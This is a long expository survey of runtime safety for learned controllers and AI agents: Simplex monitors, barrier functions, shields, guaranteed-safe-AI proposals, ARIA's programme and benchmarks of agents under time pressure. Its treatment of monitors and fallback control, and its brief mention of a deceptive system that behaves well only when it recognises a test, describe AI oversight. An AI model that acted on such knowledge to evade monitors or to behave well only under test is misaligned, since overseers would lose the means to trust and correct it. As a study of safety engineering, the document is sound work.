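All these figures depend on how the vehicle is modelled. If the road is wet and the brakes can slow the vehicle at only 3 metres per second squared, it needs almost 67 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. A program that still assumes a dry road would allow another 1.3 seconds for deliberation when a crash is already certain.

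### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha, a computer scientist, described a general way to use such a budget in a 2001 article on the Simplex architecture. The system has a complex controller that performs well but that nobody has verified, a simple fallback controller that somebody has, and a monitor that decides which of them is in charge. At each tick of the system's clock:

1. The complex controller proposes a command.
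2. The monitor predicts the state that this command would lead to.
3. If the fallback controller could still keep the system safe from that state, the monitor lets the command through.
4. If it could not, or if no command has arrived in time, the fallback controller acts instead.

Hobbs and colleagues give a short safety proof. Suppose the system starts in a state from which the fallback works. The monitor lets a command through only after checking that the fallback will also work from the next state. If the fallback acts instead, it keeps the system inside the fallback's safe set, so it will work from the next state too. The same reasoning applies at every later tick. The proof doesn't depend on how the complex controller chooses commands, so that controller can be a neural network, a person or a program that has crashed.

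If the monitor checks ten times per second and reacts without delay, the vehicle, travelling at 15 metres per second, moves 1.5 metres between checks. The monitor lets it continue for 27 checks and brakes at 2.7 seconds. With two checks per second, it has to brake at 2.5 seconds, so checking less often leaves less time to deliberate.

The monitor can't wait until the system is about to break a constraint. Foo's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on Sha's article, compares waiting that long to stopping a car just before it hits a wall. Sha's monitor switches to the fallback controller at the edge of a smaller recovery region. To find this region, engineers look for a Lyapunov function, a quantity that keeps falling while the fallback controller is running, so a system that starts below some value of it stays below that value. The region is an ellipsoid, and software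 can find the largest one that fits within the constraints.

For simple machines, engineers can compute the region in advance, so the check at each tick takes very little time. For others, the monitor simulates the fallback manoeuvre at every tick. This method adapts better to changing surroundings, but the simulation has to finish before the tick ends. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes monitors that use the available computing time to work out which states the machine could reach.

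In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha (2008) illustrates the principle with a fast, unverified sorting program and a slow, verified one. A wrapper prevents the fast program from adding, deleting or changing items. If the fast program finishes before a timer runs out and its output is in order, the system uses that output. Otherwise, the slow program sorts the items. If the sorted list is needed by a deadline, the timer must run out early enough for the slow program to finish by then.

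According to Sha, engineers still have to prove that faults in the complex part can't corrupt the simple part, that the simple part runs on time, and that it works despite the expected faults. One of Sha's examples is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller was new and sophisticated, while its secondary controller used control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The aircraft should stay within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

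### A fighter jet that recovers from a dive

In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 passed out in a tight turn, and the aircraft dropped from more than 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. An instructor in another aircraft radioed three times for the student to recover. Around the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The pilot here had the role of the complex controller.

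As Hobbs and colleagues explain, the designers of this system directly measured the time left for deliberation and called it "time available". It reaches zero when the recovery manoeuvre would just scrape the ground. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. From their judgements, the designers concluded that a recovery that started with less than 1.5 seconds available would not interfere with an alert pilot.

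The system thus leaves most of the budget to the pilot, for a practical reason. One pilot said that a single false recovery would probably make pilots turn the system off, leaving them with no protection. The requirements rank doing no harm and not interfering above preventing collisions. For example, the system must not activate during landing or aerial refuelling.

Test pilots trusted the system more when they learned that it was 98% reliable. That figure is far below the certainty of a mathematical proof, because a real aircraft also depends on working sensors and accurate terrain maps.

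### Barrier functions

A Simplex monitor switches from one controller to another, which can be abrupt. A control barrier function restricts the complex controller gradually instead. It is a function h of the state that is positive inside a control-invariant set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. A filter allows only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Well inside the set, h may fall quickly. Near the boundary it may fall only slowly, and on the boundary it may not fall at all, so the system never leaves the set.

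Engineers often write the system's motion as dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, where x is the state and u the command. The condition is then

∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0.

This is linear in u, so at each moment a fast standard method can find the allowed command closest to the one the complex controller proposed.

For the braking vehicle, h can be the spare distance, d − v²/2b. If α(h) is simply h per second, the condition limits the vehicle's acceleration a to

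a ≤ b(h/v − 1),

where h/v is the deliberation budget in seconds, without the reaction delay. With 2.75 seconds left, the limit is 10.5 metres per second squared, which is no restriction for an ordinary car. With one second left, the vehicle may no longer accelerate. With half a second left, it has to brake at 3 metres per second squared or more, and with nothing left it has to brake fully.

The guarantee holds only if some available command always satisfies the condition, as full braking does in this example. For more complicated machines, the main difficulty is finding a function for which such a command always exists. Adhikary and Dey (2026) point out that Lyapunov functions are hard to find for systems with learned controllers, and that one published method, which allows for errors in following the planned path, may find no valid command while the system is running.

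Engineers also disagree about which method gives smoother control. Hobbs and colleagues recommend filters because a Simplex system can switch rapidly back and forth, but *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) attributes this problem to filters.

### Shielding a learned policy

A shield applies the same idea to an agent that chooses from a list of actions, such as one trained by trial and reward. Alshiekh and colleagues described shields for learned policies in 2018, building on earlier work. Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, summarise how to build one:

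1. Describe the agent and its environment as a game with a finite number of states, and mark the unsafe ones.
2. For every state, compute all the actions after which the agent can still avoid the unsafe states forever, whatever the environment does.
3. While the agent runs, let these safe actions through and replace any other action with a safe one.

Nearly all the computing happens in the second step, before anyone switches the agent on. During operation, the shield only has to look up the answer. It can also run while the agent is still learning, so the agent doesn't have to learn by causing accidents.

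The number of states limits the problems this method can handle. In one of Cano Córdoba and colleagues' experiments, two cars approach an intersection. Each car has 51 possible positions and 21 possible speeds, so the pair has about 1.15 million possible states. A third car would raise the number to 1.2 billion.

### Shields that receive late observations

An ordinary shield relies on observing the current state. If observations can be up to δ steps old, the shield has only an earlier state and the actions the agent has chosen since then. Cano Córdoba and colleagues therefore build shields that allow an action only if it is safe in every state the environment could have reached in the meantime. In their model, a pedestrian can move one metre in each half-second step, so if the observation is three steps old, the pedestrian may be up to three metres from the observed position.

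Within the model, the agent still never enters an unsafe state, provided that the delay never exceeds δ and the agent starts in a state from which it can stay safe despite the delay. But the shield intervenes earlier and more often.

Cano Córdoba and colleagues tested this in CARLA, a driving simulator, with a driving program they had made more reckless. The shields prevented a collision in every test at the intersection. With longer delays, the car braked earlier, and the shield switched on and off repeatedly because it guarded against worst cases that often didn't happen. Computing the shield in advance took 13 seconds for a delay of one step and 167 seconds for three. In the worst case, this time grows exponentially with the delay.

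In the pedestrian experiment, the car occasionally entered states for which the shield had no safe action, because the model rounds distances and speeds to a grid. The car never broke the safety rule, but the proof didn't cover those states.

The method also gives each state a controllability value, which *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes as the longest delay under which the state still counts as safe. This resembles a deliberation budget, but it limits how old the agent's observations can be rather than how long the agent can think. When a shield has several safe replacements for an action, it can choose the one that leads to states with high controllability values. The experiments also tested a simpler rule that keeps the agent as many steps as possible from any unsafe state. This rule needed less computing and led to almost as few interventions.

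Since real delays vary, designers have to choose a generous δ. They can also add a rule that starts a fallback as soon as the delay reaches δ, but the fallback must work without further observations.

### Planning that can stop early

The theory of interruptible algorithms leaves a gap, because an agent that stops planning early may begin a manoeuvre it can't finish safely. Scokaert, Mayne and Rawlings closed this gap for a common type of controller in a 1999 paper on suboptimal model predictive control. Such a controller works as follows:

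1. It plans a fixed number of commands that respect all the constraints and lead to a small region in which a simple controller is known to be safe.
2. It carries out the first command.
3. It makes a new plan from the resulting state.

Finding the best plan may take longer than one step allows, but the controller can stay safe without it. It can take the previous plan, remove the command it has just carried out, and add one command from the simple controller at the end. The previous plan was safe and ended in the safe region, so the shifted plan is safe too. The planner starts from this shifted plan, improves it if there is time, and can stop at any moment.

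Suppose the vehicle at 15 metres per second makes a new plan every half second. Its first plan is to cruise for one step, brake for five and then stand still, which takes 26.25 of the available 60 metres. After the first step, the shifted plan is to brake for five steps and remain at rest. The vehicle follows this plan unless the planner finds in time that cruising for another step is safe.

The method also preserves stability, which here means that the system still settles at its target. Let J be the total cost of a plan and ℓ the cost of its first step, where a step costs nothing only if the system is at the target. Removing the first command saves ℓ. If the designer has chosen the final region and its cost suitably, the added command doesn't raise the total, so

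J(shifted plan) ≤ J(previous plan) − ℓ.

The controller accepts a new plan only if its total cost is no higher than the shifted plan's. This total therefore falls by at least ℓ at every step, and since it can't fall below zero, the step costs must shrink towards zero. The system then approaches its target even if the planner never finds an optimal plan.

The argument holds only if the controller starts with a safe plan, so it gives no protection while the controller is still looking for one. It also requires the vehicle to end up where the model predicted. If the road is wet or the obstacle starts moving towards the vehicle, the shifted plan may fail. More robust versions of the method keep a margin for such errors.

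Hobbs and colleagues describe a similar method for Simplex systems whose backup planner is unverified. The system checks each backup trajectory before relying on it, and follows the last safe one if the planner fails to find another. Then even a neural network can serve as the backup planner, because safety depends on the check.

### Recent work on learned controllers

Engineers call these methods runtime assurance, because the system checks its safety while it runs. Much recent work applies them to controllers that contain neural networks. Jäger and colleagues designed a Simplex system for mobile robots that chooses between several verified fallback controllers, which gives the unverified main controller more freedom. The system kept the robot safe when they introduced faults and when the main controller had learned by imitating examples.

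A monitor also needs to know the state of the world. If a learned vision system misses an obstacle, the monitor calculates the budget for an empty road. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends the approach to perception by combining a learned component with a safety component that works differently, because identical copies tend to fail together. A fallback designed for an intact machine may also not work on a damaged one. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) therefore uses a more robust fallback that can handle some physical failures as well as software faults.

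Individually safe moves can add up to a bad result. A vehicle might avoid every collision but drive too far to return on its remaining fuel. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that earlier systems mostly check for local dangers such as collisions and leaving the road. The paper's monitor checks whether a high-level command leaves the vehicle able to reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget.

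*GURU* (2026) is the closest of these systems to a general AI agent. It applies Simplex to a hierarchy of learned agents for engineering and operations. The monitor is a rules engine, and the fallback is a trusted conventional program, such as a validated equation solver or an algorithm that detects and avoids other aircraft. This works because a trusted program already exists for each task. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) adds that engineers have to design the switching rule separately for every use.

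### Can the proofs cover general AI agents?

Every proof described here needs a model of the environment, a written definition of harm and an available fallback. For the braking vehicle, the model is a few lines of physics, harm means reaching the obstacle, and the fallback is the brakes.

An agent that manages a database meets these conditions fairly well. Harm could mean lost or altered records, and the fallback could be restoring a recent backup. Deleting the last backup would take the system out of its safe set even if every record was still correct, because no fallback could repair the next mistake. A monitor could block that command without judging the agent's reasons. The deliberation budget would be the time left before someone relied on a wrong record.

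An agent that negotiates contracts by email meets the conditions poorly. Nobody has an equation for how the other side will react, a misleading promise is hard to define precisely, and no fallback can undo a message once the recipient has read it. Engineers could require human approval before each message, but then the agent would again have to wait for an overseer.

If the conditions hold, a fallback also makes deferral safer. The agent can wait for an overseer until its budget runs out, and then the fallback takes over. Plaut and colleagues' theorem about asking a mentor requires a nearly harmless way to wait, and the fallback provides one. But it doesn't help if the overseer always takes longer than the budget, because the fallback will always act first.

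### The case for guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend such proofs to much more general systems. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that AI systems in safety-critical uses should come with a quantitative guarantee based on:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
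- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or proves a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

They argue that testing can't provide such a guarantee. Testers may miss a rare failure, conditions may change after the tests, and a deceptive system might behave well only when it recognises a test. They compare AI with early bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, before engineers had better theories.

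In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark goes further, arguing that it should be illegal to build artificial general intelligence without at least a quantitative limit on its risk, just as companies may not sell drugs without one.

Dalrymple and colleagues write that switching a system off isn't always safe. Nobody should simply disable a self-driving car's controller while the car is driving, for example, so they say a guaranteed safe system needs a trustworthy backup that can bring it to a safe state. Their design is essentially a Simplex system with a more ambitious world model. While the AI system runs, a monitor would look for signs that the world model is wrong, and the backup would take over if the monitor found any.

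They also suggest proving safety only for a limited period. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a guarantee over n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A system that takes ten steps per second takes 36,000 in an hour. If ε is one in a million, the guarantee holds for the whole hour with probability at least 96%. If ε is one in ten thousand, the formula gives less than 3%. Operators can therefore let the system run for a short period, then switch it to a safe mode unless the verifier approves another period.

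The verifier also has to finish in time. A proof can be hard to find but easy to check, so developers can spend months looking for one before they deploy a system. But if the AI system invents a new plan in an emergency, the search for a proof of that plan has to succeed before time runs out. Otherwise the backup has to act, however good the plan is.

People may be the hardest part of the world to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a range of possible human behaviour and proving safety for all of it, which avoids predicting what a particular person will do. But a wide range may leave no plan that counts as safe, as with Fraichard's robot in a room full of people, and a narrower one may omit something a person then does.

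Dalrymple and colleagues answer this kind of doubt by arguing that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that theirs at least states them openly. They also argue that an AI system can be dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which implies that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. The first reply is convincing, but the second is weaker because a safety proof needs a model that covers everything relevant that could go wrong, which is more than a dangerous system needs to make its own plan work.

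### The critics

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. The software of the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021, came with a guarantee against certain programming faults, but no guarantee that the landing would succeed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one estimate, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk. Dickson also notes that companies have invested heavily in self-driving cars but offer no proof that the cars won't crash.

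Dickson expects other threats to be even harder to handle. One proposal is to prove that a machine that makes DNA will not produce anything harmful. Dickson replies that predicting exactly how a new virus affects people would require simulating whole human bodies for years, while a leading simulation in 2022 covered twenty minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Even with a perfect model, nobody could measure the starting state of a body in enough detail.

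One reader objected that this standard is too high, since Dalrymple and colleagues also propose narrower guarantees, such as that a machine can't make certain known pathogens. That guarantee would not require a simulated body, but it would not cover unlisted pathogens, so it is much weaker than a guarantee that the machine will do no harm.

Dickson concedes that engineers might be able to prove something about a simplified model of an AI system, as long as the proof covers only a short time. For the braking vehicle, such a proof is nearly all they need. The model has to include a margin for bad roads and worn brakes, but the proof has to hold only until the vehicle stops. A short-term proof is much less useful for an agent whose actions may cause harm years later.

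Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, raises two further objections in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. The first is that even a small language model is far too large for verification tools to analyse, but this doesn't affect Simplex, since nobody has to verify the complex controller. The second is that if a proof relies on a world model, someone still has to show that the model matches reality. Control engineers face this problem with every machine, but they can run physical tests, such as measuring a car's braking distance on a track, and there is no comparable test for how a whole society will react to an AI system.

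### Changes in a British research programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a large programme to put these ideas into practice. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) describes the original plan, in which a "gatekeeper" AI would keep other AI agents within agreed limits for a particular task, such as balancing an electricity grid.

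The agency later cancelled its selection of a team to develop specialised AI for this work, shortly before applications were due to close. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains that general AI models were improving so fast that they would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. The programme also widened its scope from controlling physical systems to software, hardware and other areas.

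Nora Ammann later took over as director. She explains in *Safeguarded AI* that by May 2026, timely international agreement on using gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme moved £18 million into tools that help AI agents produce proofs and made cybersecurity its first area of application.

Some of these tools could help with the difficult search for safe sets. An AI system would look for a barrier function or a similar certificate, and a small trusted program would check it. Ammann expects that as AI takes over more of the proving, people will have to concentrate on checking the specifications and assumptions. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. Dickson's objection is weaker for a firewall than for a car or a virus, because the system to be modelled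 is mostly software.

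## Experiments on AI agents in environments that do not wait

The safety proof for a Simplex system holds even if its complex controller copes badly with time pressure, because a verified fallback can always take over. Agents built on language models usually have no such fallback, so their safety depends heavily on how well they keep up with their environment. Researchers have begun to measure this in games and on robots, often by giving an agent the same task twice, first with the environment paused while the agent thinks and then with it running.

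### A fast model and a slow one

Wen and colleagues built three games for such tests and called the set Real-Time Reasoning Gym. In Freeway, the player crosses several lanes of traffic. In Snake, it eats apples that soon disappear. In Overcooked, it makes soup with a partner who doesn't wait for it. The default action keeps the player moving in Freeway and Snake, and leaves it idle in Overcooked.

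The games measure time in tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model writes one after another. A game might advance one step for every 8,000 tokens, so the result doesn't depend on how fast the computer is.

Wen and colleagues compared three main designs, using two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek:

- The reactive agent runs V3, which answers without long reasoning, and chooses an action at every update.
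- The planning agent runs R1, which reasons at length while the game goes on and then carries out a whole sequence of moves.
- The combined agent, AgileThinker, runs both models in parallel threads.

The combined agent works like this:

1. The planning thread starts from the current state and reasons without interruption, even as that state becomes stale.
2. Shortly before each update, the reactive thread receives the latest state and whatever the planning thread has written so far.
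3. The reactive thread chooses one action before the update arrives.

In one game of Snake, the reactive agent went for the nearest apple and trapped itself, crashing three moves later. The planning agent had recognised the trap, but it was still reasoning about an old state and hadn't acted on this. The combined agent used the unfinished reasoning to head for a safer apple.

The scores below range from 0 to 1 and are averages over the three games. In the middle column, the tasks get harder while the speed stays fixed at 8,000 tokens per update. In the last column, the tasks are of medium difficulty and the time per update shrinks from 32,000 tokens to 4,000.

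| Agent | Easy to hard tasks | Low to high time pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Reactive | 0.89 to 0.15 | 0.39 throughout |
| Planning | 0.31 to 0.04 | 0.92 to 0.05 |
| Combined | 0.88 to 0.50 | 0.90 to 0.58 |

The combined agent doesn't always score highest. On easy tasks, the reactive agent did slightly better than the combined one in Freeway and Snake. With 32,000 tokens per update, the planning agent scored 0.96 in Snake, against 0.83 for the combined agent. When Wen and colleagues repeated the hard tasks with a newer model, V3.2, at 4,000 tokens per update, the combined agent scored lower than the reactive one in Freeway (0.45 against 0.47) and Overcooked (0.45 against 0.52). Running two threads seems to help when there is enough time for some useful planning but not enough to finish it.

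The combined agent also takes more computing. When throughput was limited and the threads no longer ran fully in parallel, it scored 0.72, 0.58 and 0.85 in the three games. It was still well ahead of the reactive agent in Freeway and Overcooked and somewhat ahead in Snake.

A simpler approach, running R1 alone and cutting it off when time runs out, failed almost completely. Its average score was 0.01 on medium tasks with a limit of 4,000 tokens. R1 usually produced a usable action only if it finished reasoning within the limit, so it behaves like a contract algorithm that isn't given its running time in advance. The reactive thread partly fixes this because it can choose a move based on unfinished reasoning, though with no guarantee of the move's quality.

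On DeepSeek's servers, 8,000 tokens took about six minutes. Wen and colleagues repeated the comparison in real time, with the games advancing every six minutes, and the combined agent again came first in all three. So the advantage isn't an artefact of measuring time in tokens, but traffic changes much faster than these games did.

### Training against the clock

AgileThinker's designers fix in advance how much of each update goes to the reactive thread. Schneider and colleagues instead trained a single model to decide for itself when to stop thinking. They call the approach real-time reasoning training, and it has three parts:

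- The agent practises in the real-time version of the game, so it experiences the cost of being late.
- New observations enter its context while it is still reasoning. An agent that is planning to step forward can therefore see a car arrive and change its mind.
- The game speeds up gradually. It starts at 1,600 tokens per update and ends at the target speed after 640 training steps. For a target of 50 tokens, the interval shrinks by about a fifth every 40 steps.

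The experiments used Frogger, another road-crossing game, and custom versions of Snake. For each game, agents were trained on three tasks and tested on a fourth that was held back from training.

When the time per update fell from 400 tokens to 50, their agent lost 18% of its reward on its training tasks and 31% on the new ones. An agent trained in the synchronous version lost at least 97% on all of these tasks. AgileThinker, which was built on that synchronous agent, lost 60% on the training tasks and 52% on the new ones, where its average reward was only 18% of the maximum.

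Schneider and colleagues also added the three parts one at a time in Snake. The table shows the share of the maximum reward as each part is added, from left to right.

| Tasks and speed | Synchronous training | + practice in real time | + observations during reasoning | + gradual speeding up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, 200 tokens per update | 16% | 56% | 94% | 94% |
| Familiar, 100 tokens | 3% | 54% | 57% | 90% |
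| Familiar, 50 tokens | 2% | 55% | 60% | 85% |
| New, 200 tokens | 17% | 57% | 67% | 89% |
| New, 100 tokens | 2% | 56% | 56% | 73% |
| New, 50 tokens | 1% | 52% | 57% | 60% |

Practice in real time makes the largest difference, about 48 percentage points on average. Observations during reasoning help most at the slowest speed, where the agent has time to use them. The gradual increase in speed matters more under time pressure, although it adds only three points on the new task at 50 tokens.

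How the agents fail is more informative than the averages. In Frogger's new task, the frog must cross the road and return. At 50 tokens per update, the synchronous agent lost every round by inaction but never made a bad move. Another agent, trained with a fixed cap on its thinking before each action, was never late but stepped into danger in 76% of rounds. The agent with all three kinds of training was too late in 19% of rounds, moved badly in 12% and won the other 69%.

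This is good evidence that agents can learn timing as a skill and that they don't learn it from synchronous training. All the agents started from the same model and were trained with the same settings, and the synchronous one had clearly learned the game. It is less certain how far the result extends, because the model, Qwen3-4B, is small (four billion parameters) and the games are flat grids with a handful of possible moves. Gradual speeding up also requires control over the environment's clock, which is possible in a driving simulator but not on a real road.

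### The strongest models, paused and live

*Gym-Anything-RT* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) tested whether a much more capable model can cope with environments that do not wait, without special training. It used 100 small visual games, which agents play from screenshots with a mouse and keyboard. In one game, the agent has to type a code on a keyboard whose keys keep moving.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won 75% of the games at the highest difficulty when they paused for it to think and 9% when they kept running. Claude Opus 5.5 won 5% of the games that kept running. One author, also seeing the games for the first time, won nine of a sample of 20.

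Slowing the games without pausing them produced win rates between those two results. Astra won 17% of games at a quarter of normal speed, 48% at a sixteenth and 57% at a sixty-fourth. At the slowest of these speeds, ten seconds of thought take only 0.16 seconds of game time, but Astra's win rate was still 18 percentage points lower than when the games were paused.

More reasoning helped only when the game allowed time for it. Raising Astra's reasoning effort from low to very high improved its paused result from 58% to 75%, but its live result only from 8% to 9%. Weaker models had other problems too. The open model Qwen3.8-27B won only 2% of the versions that Aggarwal and Welleck had changed to not require real-time play, so speed can't be its main difficulty.

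In a separate set of six games, *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-6.1-sol, which takes about 19 seconds to respond, with Jev, a model that picks from a list of actions in about half a second. GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of the six games when they paused while the models responded. When the games kept running, GPT-6.1-sol averaged 1.51 points out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.51. Speed alone isn't enough to score well, though, since none of the ten models that answered in under a second averaged more than 16.62.

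The effect also appears outside arcade games. *Reflex First, Reflect Later* (Zheng, Mao and colleagues, 2025) converted thinking time into simulated time in a set of hazard scenes, and the agents' performance changed substantially. *Win Fast or Lose Slow* (2025) adds a test based on high-frequency trading. A developer who chooses a model by its score in a synchronous test may therefore pick the wrong one for a real-time job.

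### Thinking before the game or between games

A slow model can still be useful if it does its thinking when nothing is at stake. Aggarwal and Welleck let Astra write and run programs during the games, and its live result rose from 9% to 31%. Astra wrote a script for the moving keyboard that found each key in the screenshot and clicked it within 200 milliseconds, so Astra only had to decide what the script should do. This works less well when a program can't reliably extract the important information from the screenshot, or when nobody can prepare for the situation in advance.

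Pan and colleagues used the time between games. GPT-6.1-sol acts as a teacher and Jev as its student:

1. The student plays at full speed, and the teacher studies its failures.
2. The teacher returns to saved moments, tries other moves with the game paused or slowed, and writes instructions.
3. The student tries out draft instructions at full speed, and the teacher revises them.
4. The student adopts the new instructions for a game only if they raise its score on a separate set of tasks.

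After two rounds, Jev's average had risen from 13.51 to 24.19, with no help from the teacher during play. The teacher's experiments and the student's trials both seem necessary. After one round, the average was 14.14 with only the experiments, 13.07 with only the trials and 19.35 with both. Finding a correct move in a paused game apparently helps little until someone has checked that the student can make it in time.

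The same instructions raised the average of three other models, but one of them, StartLux 27B, dropped from 33 to 24 in Tetris. Pan and colleagues point out that a teacher may write a harmful instruction, which a fast agent can follow many times before a person intervenes. The method also needs situations that it can restore and replay, so an agent cannot learn this way from a real crash.

### Robots that plan while they move

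Most companies can still avoid using agents in environments that do not wait. In the survey for *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), developers called delays a critical obstacle for only 14.8% of deployed agents, which may reflect a preference for tasks that do not need a fast response. Voice assistants and robots are exceptions.

Many recent robots run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The model usually plans a short sequence of movements, called a chunk, and the robot carries out part of it. In the simplest arrangement, the robot then stops while the model computes the next chunk. An arm above a table can often hold its position safely during that time, but a robot that is balancing or catching something has to start computing the next chunk early and keep moving in the meantime.

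The new chunk may then not fit the old one. Suppose that the arm is passing over an obstacle when the model finishes a chunk that passes under it. A sudden switch would jerk the arm, and averaging the two could send it into the obstacle. Real-time chunking, which Black, Galliker and Levine (2025) introduced in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, handles this as follows:

1. The model estimates how many movements the robot will make before the next chunk is ready, using the longest recent delay.
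2. It treats those movements as fixed, because the robot is already committed to them.
3. It fills in the rest of the new chunk so that it continues smoothly from the fixed part and takes account of the latest camera images.

The experiments included 480 trials on a two-armed robot, with tasks such as folding shirts and lighting a candle with a match. Adding 100 or 200 milliseconds of delay did not measurably affect the method's performance. When the robot instead paused to compute its next actions, it got steadily less done as the delay grew. Averaging successive chunks of actions made the arms shake so violently with the added delay that the robot's protective stop triggered. That stop is a simple fallback of the kind control engineers rely on, and it did not depend on any information about the model.

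Like the game-playing agents, robots can learn to handle delay during training. Black, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking*, simulated delays while training the model. In simulation, this beat the original method at delays of two or more control steps, and on real robots it did equally well with less computation. The designer has to choose the range of delays beforehand. Black, Ren and colleagues chose delays of up to 200 milliseconds, and a slower connection would exceed that range. *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026) applies a similar scheme to an open model whose computation takes 80 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card. It also requires the committed movements to last at least as long as the computation.

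In *VLASH* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), the robot calculates where its arm will be when the next chunk of actions takes effect, and plans from there. This cut its reaction time by a factor of up to 11.8 compared with pausing to plan, and the robot could keep up a ping-pong rally with a person. The calculation relies on movements the robot has already committed to, so it covers only the robot's own body, and the ball's future position remains a guess.

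*Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Agouzoul, 2026) independently compares four methods on the same simulated tasks, with less encouraging results than the original papers. With a delay of 20 control steps, success in one set of arm tasks fell from about 75% to 20% for real-time chunking, and from about 61% to 10–12% for switching chunks without any correction. The best method at most delays adds a small network that adjusts every movement using the latest image, and its success fell only from about 70% to 58%. The ranking also changed from one set of tasks to another. Training with simulated delays lost almost no success in fast physics puzzles but roughly half in the arm tasks.

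These figures don't directly contradict the trials on the two-armed robot, which used a different model, had a somewhat shorter delay and, in most tasks, allowed time to try again. But an engineer can't assume that a result about delay on one robot will hold for another. Even on the same robot, the delay can vary greatly with where the model runs. Agouzoul estimates that a model that causes a delay of one control step on a local graphics card would cause a delay of 13 steps on a slow cloud server over a 4G connection.

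### High scores and safe behaviour

An agent can crash often and still score well in these games. In Wen and colleagues' Freeway, a car that hits the player only sends it back to the start. In their Snake, dying subtracts one point on a scale from −1 to 15, and the snake misses any apples it would have eaten later. Pan and colleagues record the furthest point an agent reaches, which a later crash doesn't reduce. These are reasonable ways to score a game, but they give collisions less weight than a safety test should. Frogger is closer to a safety test because a collision ends the round. At the highest speed, the best agent failed in 31% of rounds.

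Schneider and colleagues tested each agent on 2,048 rounds at each speed, which is too few to rule out rare accidents. Even if an agent had won every round at one speed, and the rounds were independent, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that it loses fewer than about one round in 680. At that rate, an agent playing one round a minute would crash about twice a day.

AgileThinker somewhat resembles a Simplex system, since a fast component always has an action ready while a slow one works on a better one. But its fast component is another language model that nobody has verified, and no monitor checks whether the next move will leave a safe move after it. Its default actions aren't safe either, because a snake that keeps going straight will eventually hit a wall. A Simplex monitor for Snake would allow a move only if a simple routine, such as following the snake's own tail, could still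 keep it alive afterwards. The language models could then be late or wrong without killing the snake, although it might eat fewer apples.

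## Experiments on whether AI models are less safe with less time to think

An agent that is short of time may miss a deadline, but it may also fail to notice that an action is harmful or against its rules. In 2024, Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, a method that teaches a language model its developer's written safety rules and trains it to reason about them before it answers. If asked to help with a fraud, for example, the model might reason that the rule on fraud applies and refuse. If safety depends on this reasoning, a model that has to answer quickly should break its rules more often. Experiments support that prediction for some models and tasks and contradict it for others.

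### Short reasoning, stated deadlines and moving worlds

"Time pressure" can mean three different things in such experiments. Suppose that a language model is defending a computer network.

- Short reasoning: the software that runs the model stops its reasoning after 500 tokens. Nobody mentions time, and the attacker waits for the model to act.
- A stated deadline: a message tells the model to restore a service within ten minutes. The model can still reason for as long as it likes, because the simulation does not advance until it acts.
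- A moving world: the attacker reaches another machine every ten seconds, whether or not anyone has told the model.

Time pressure can make a model less safe in three ways. Short reasoning leaves the model less of the computation it might need to recognise harm. A stated deadline doesn't reduce computation, but it gives the model a reason to put the task ahead of the rules. When the world keeps changing while the model thinks, its information goes stale and the default action can take effect before it decides. A model that copes well with one of these pressures may therefore fail under another.

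### Whether the model decides before it reasons

In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) tested four open-weight models: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. They gave each model 2,500 harmful requests and 6,750 harmless ones and recorded which ones it refused. They then trained a simple classifier to predict the outcome from the model's internal state at the first token of its reasoning.

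The classifier's AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.95, depending on the model. AUROC is the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen refusal above a randomly chosen case of compliance, so guessing would score 0.5. A classifier that saw only the first word did little better than that. The signal is in the model's internal state and rises sharply as the model finishes reading the request.

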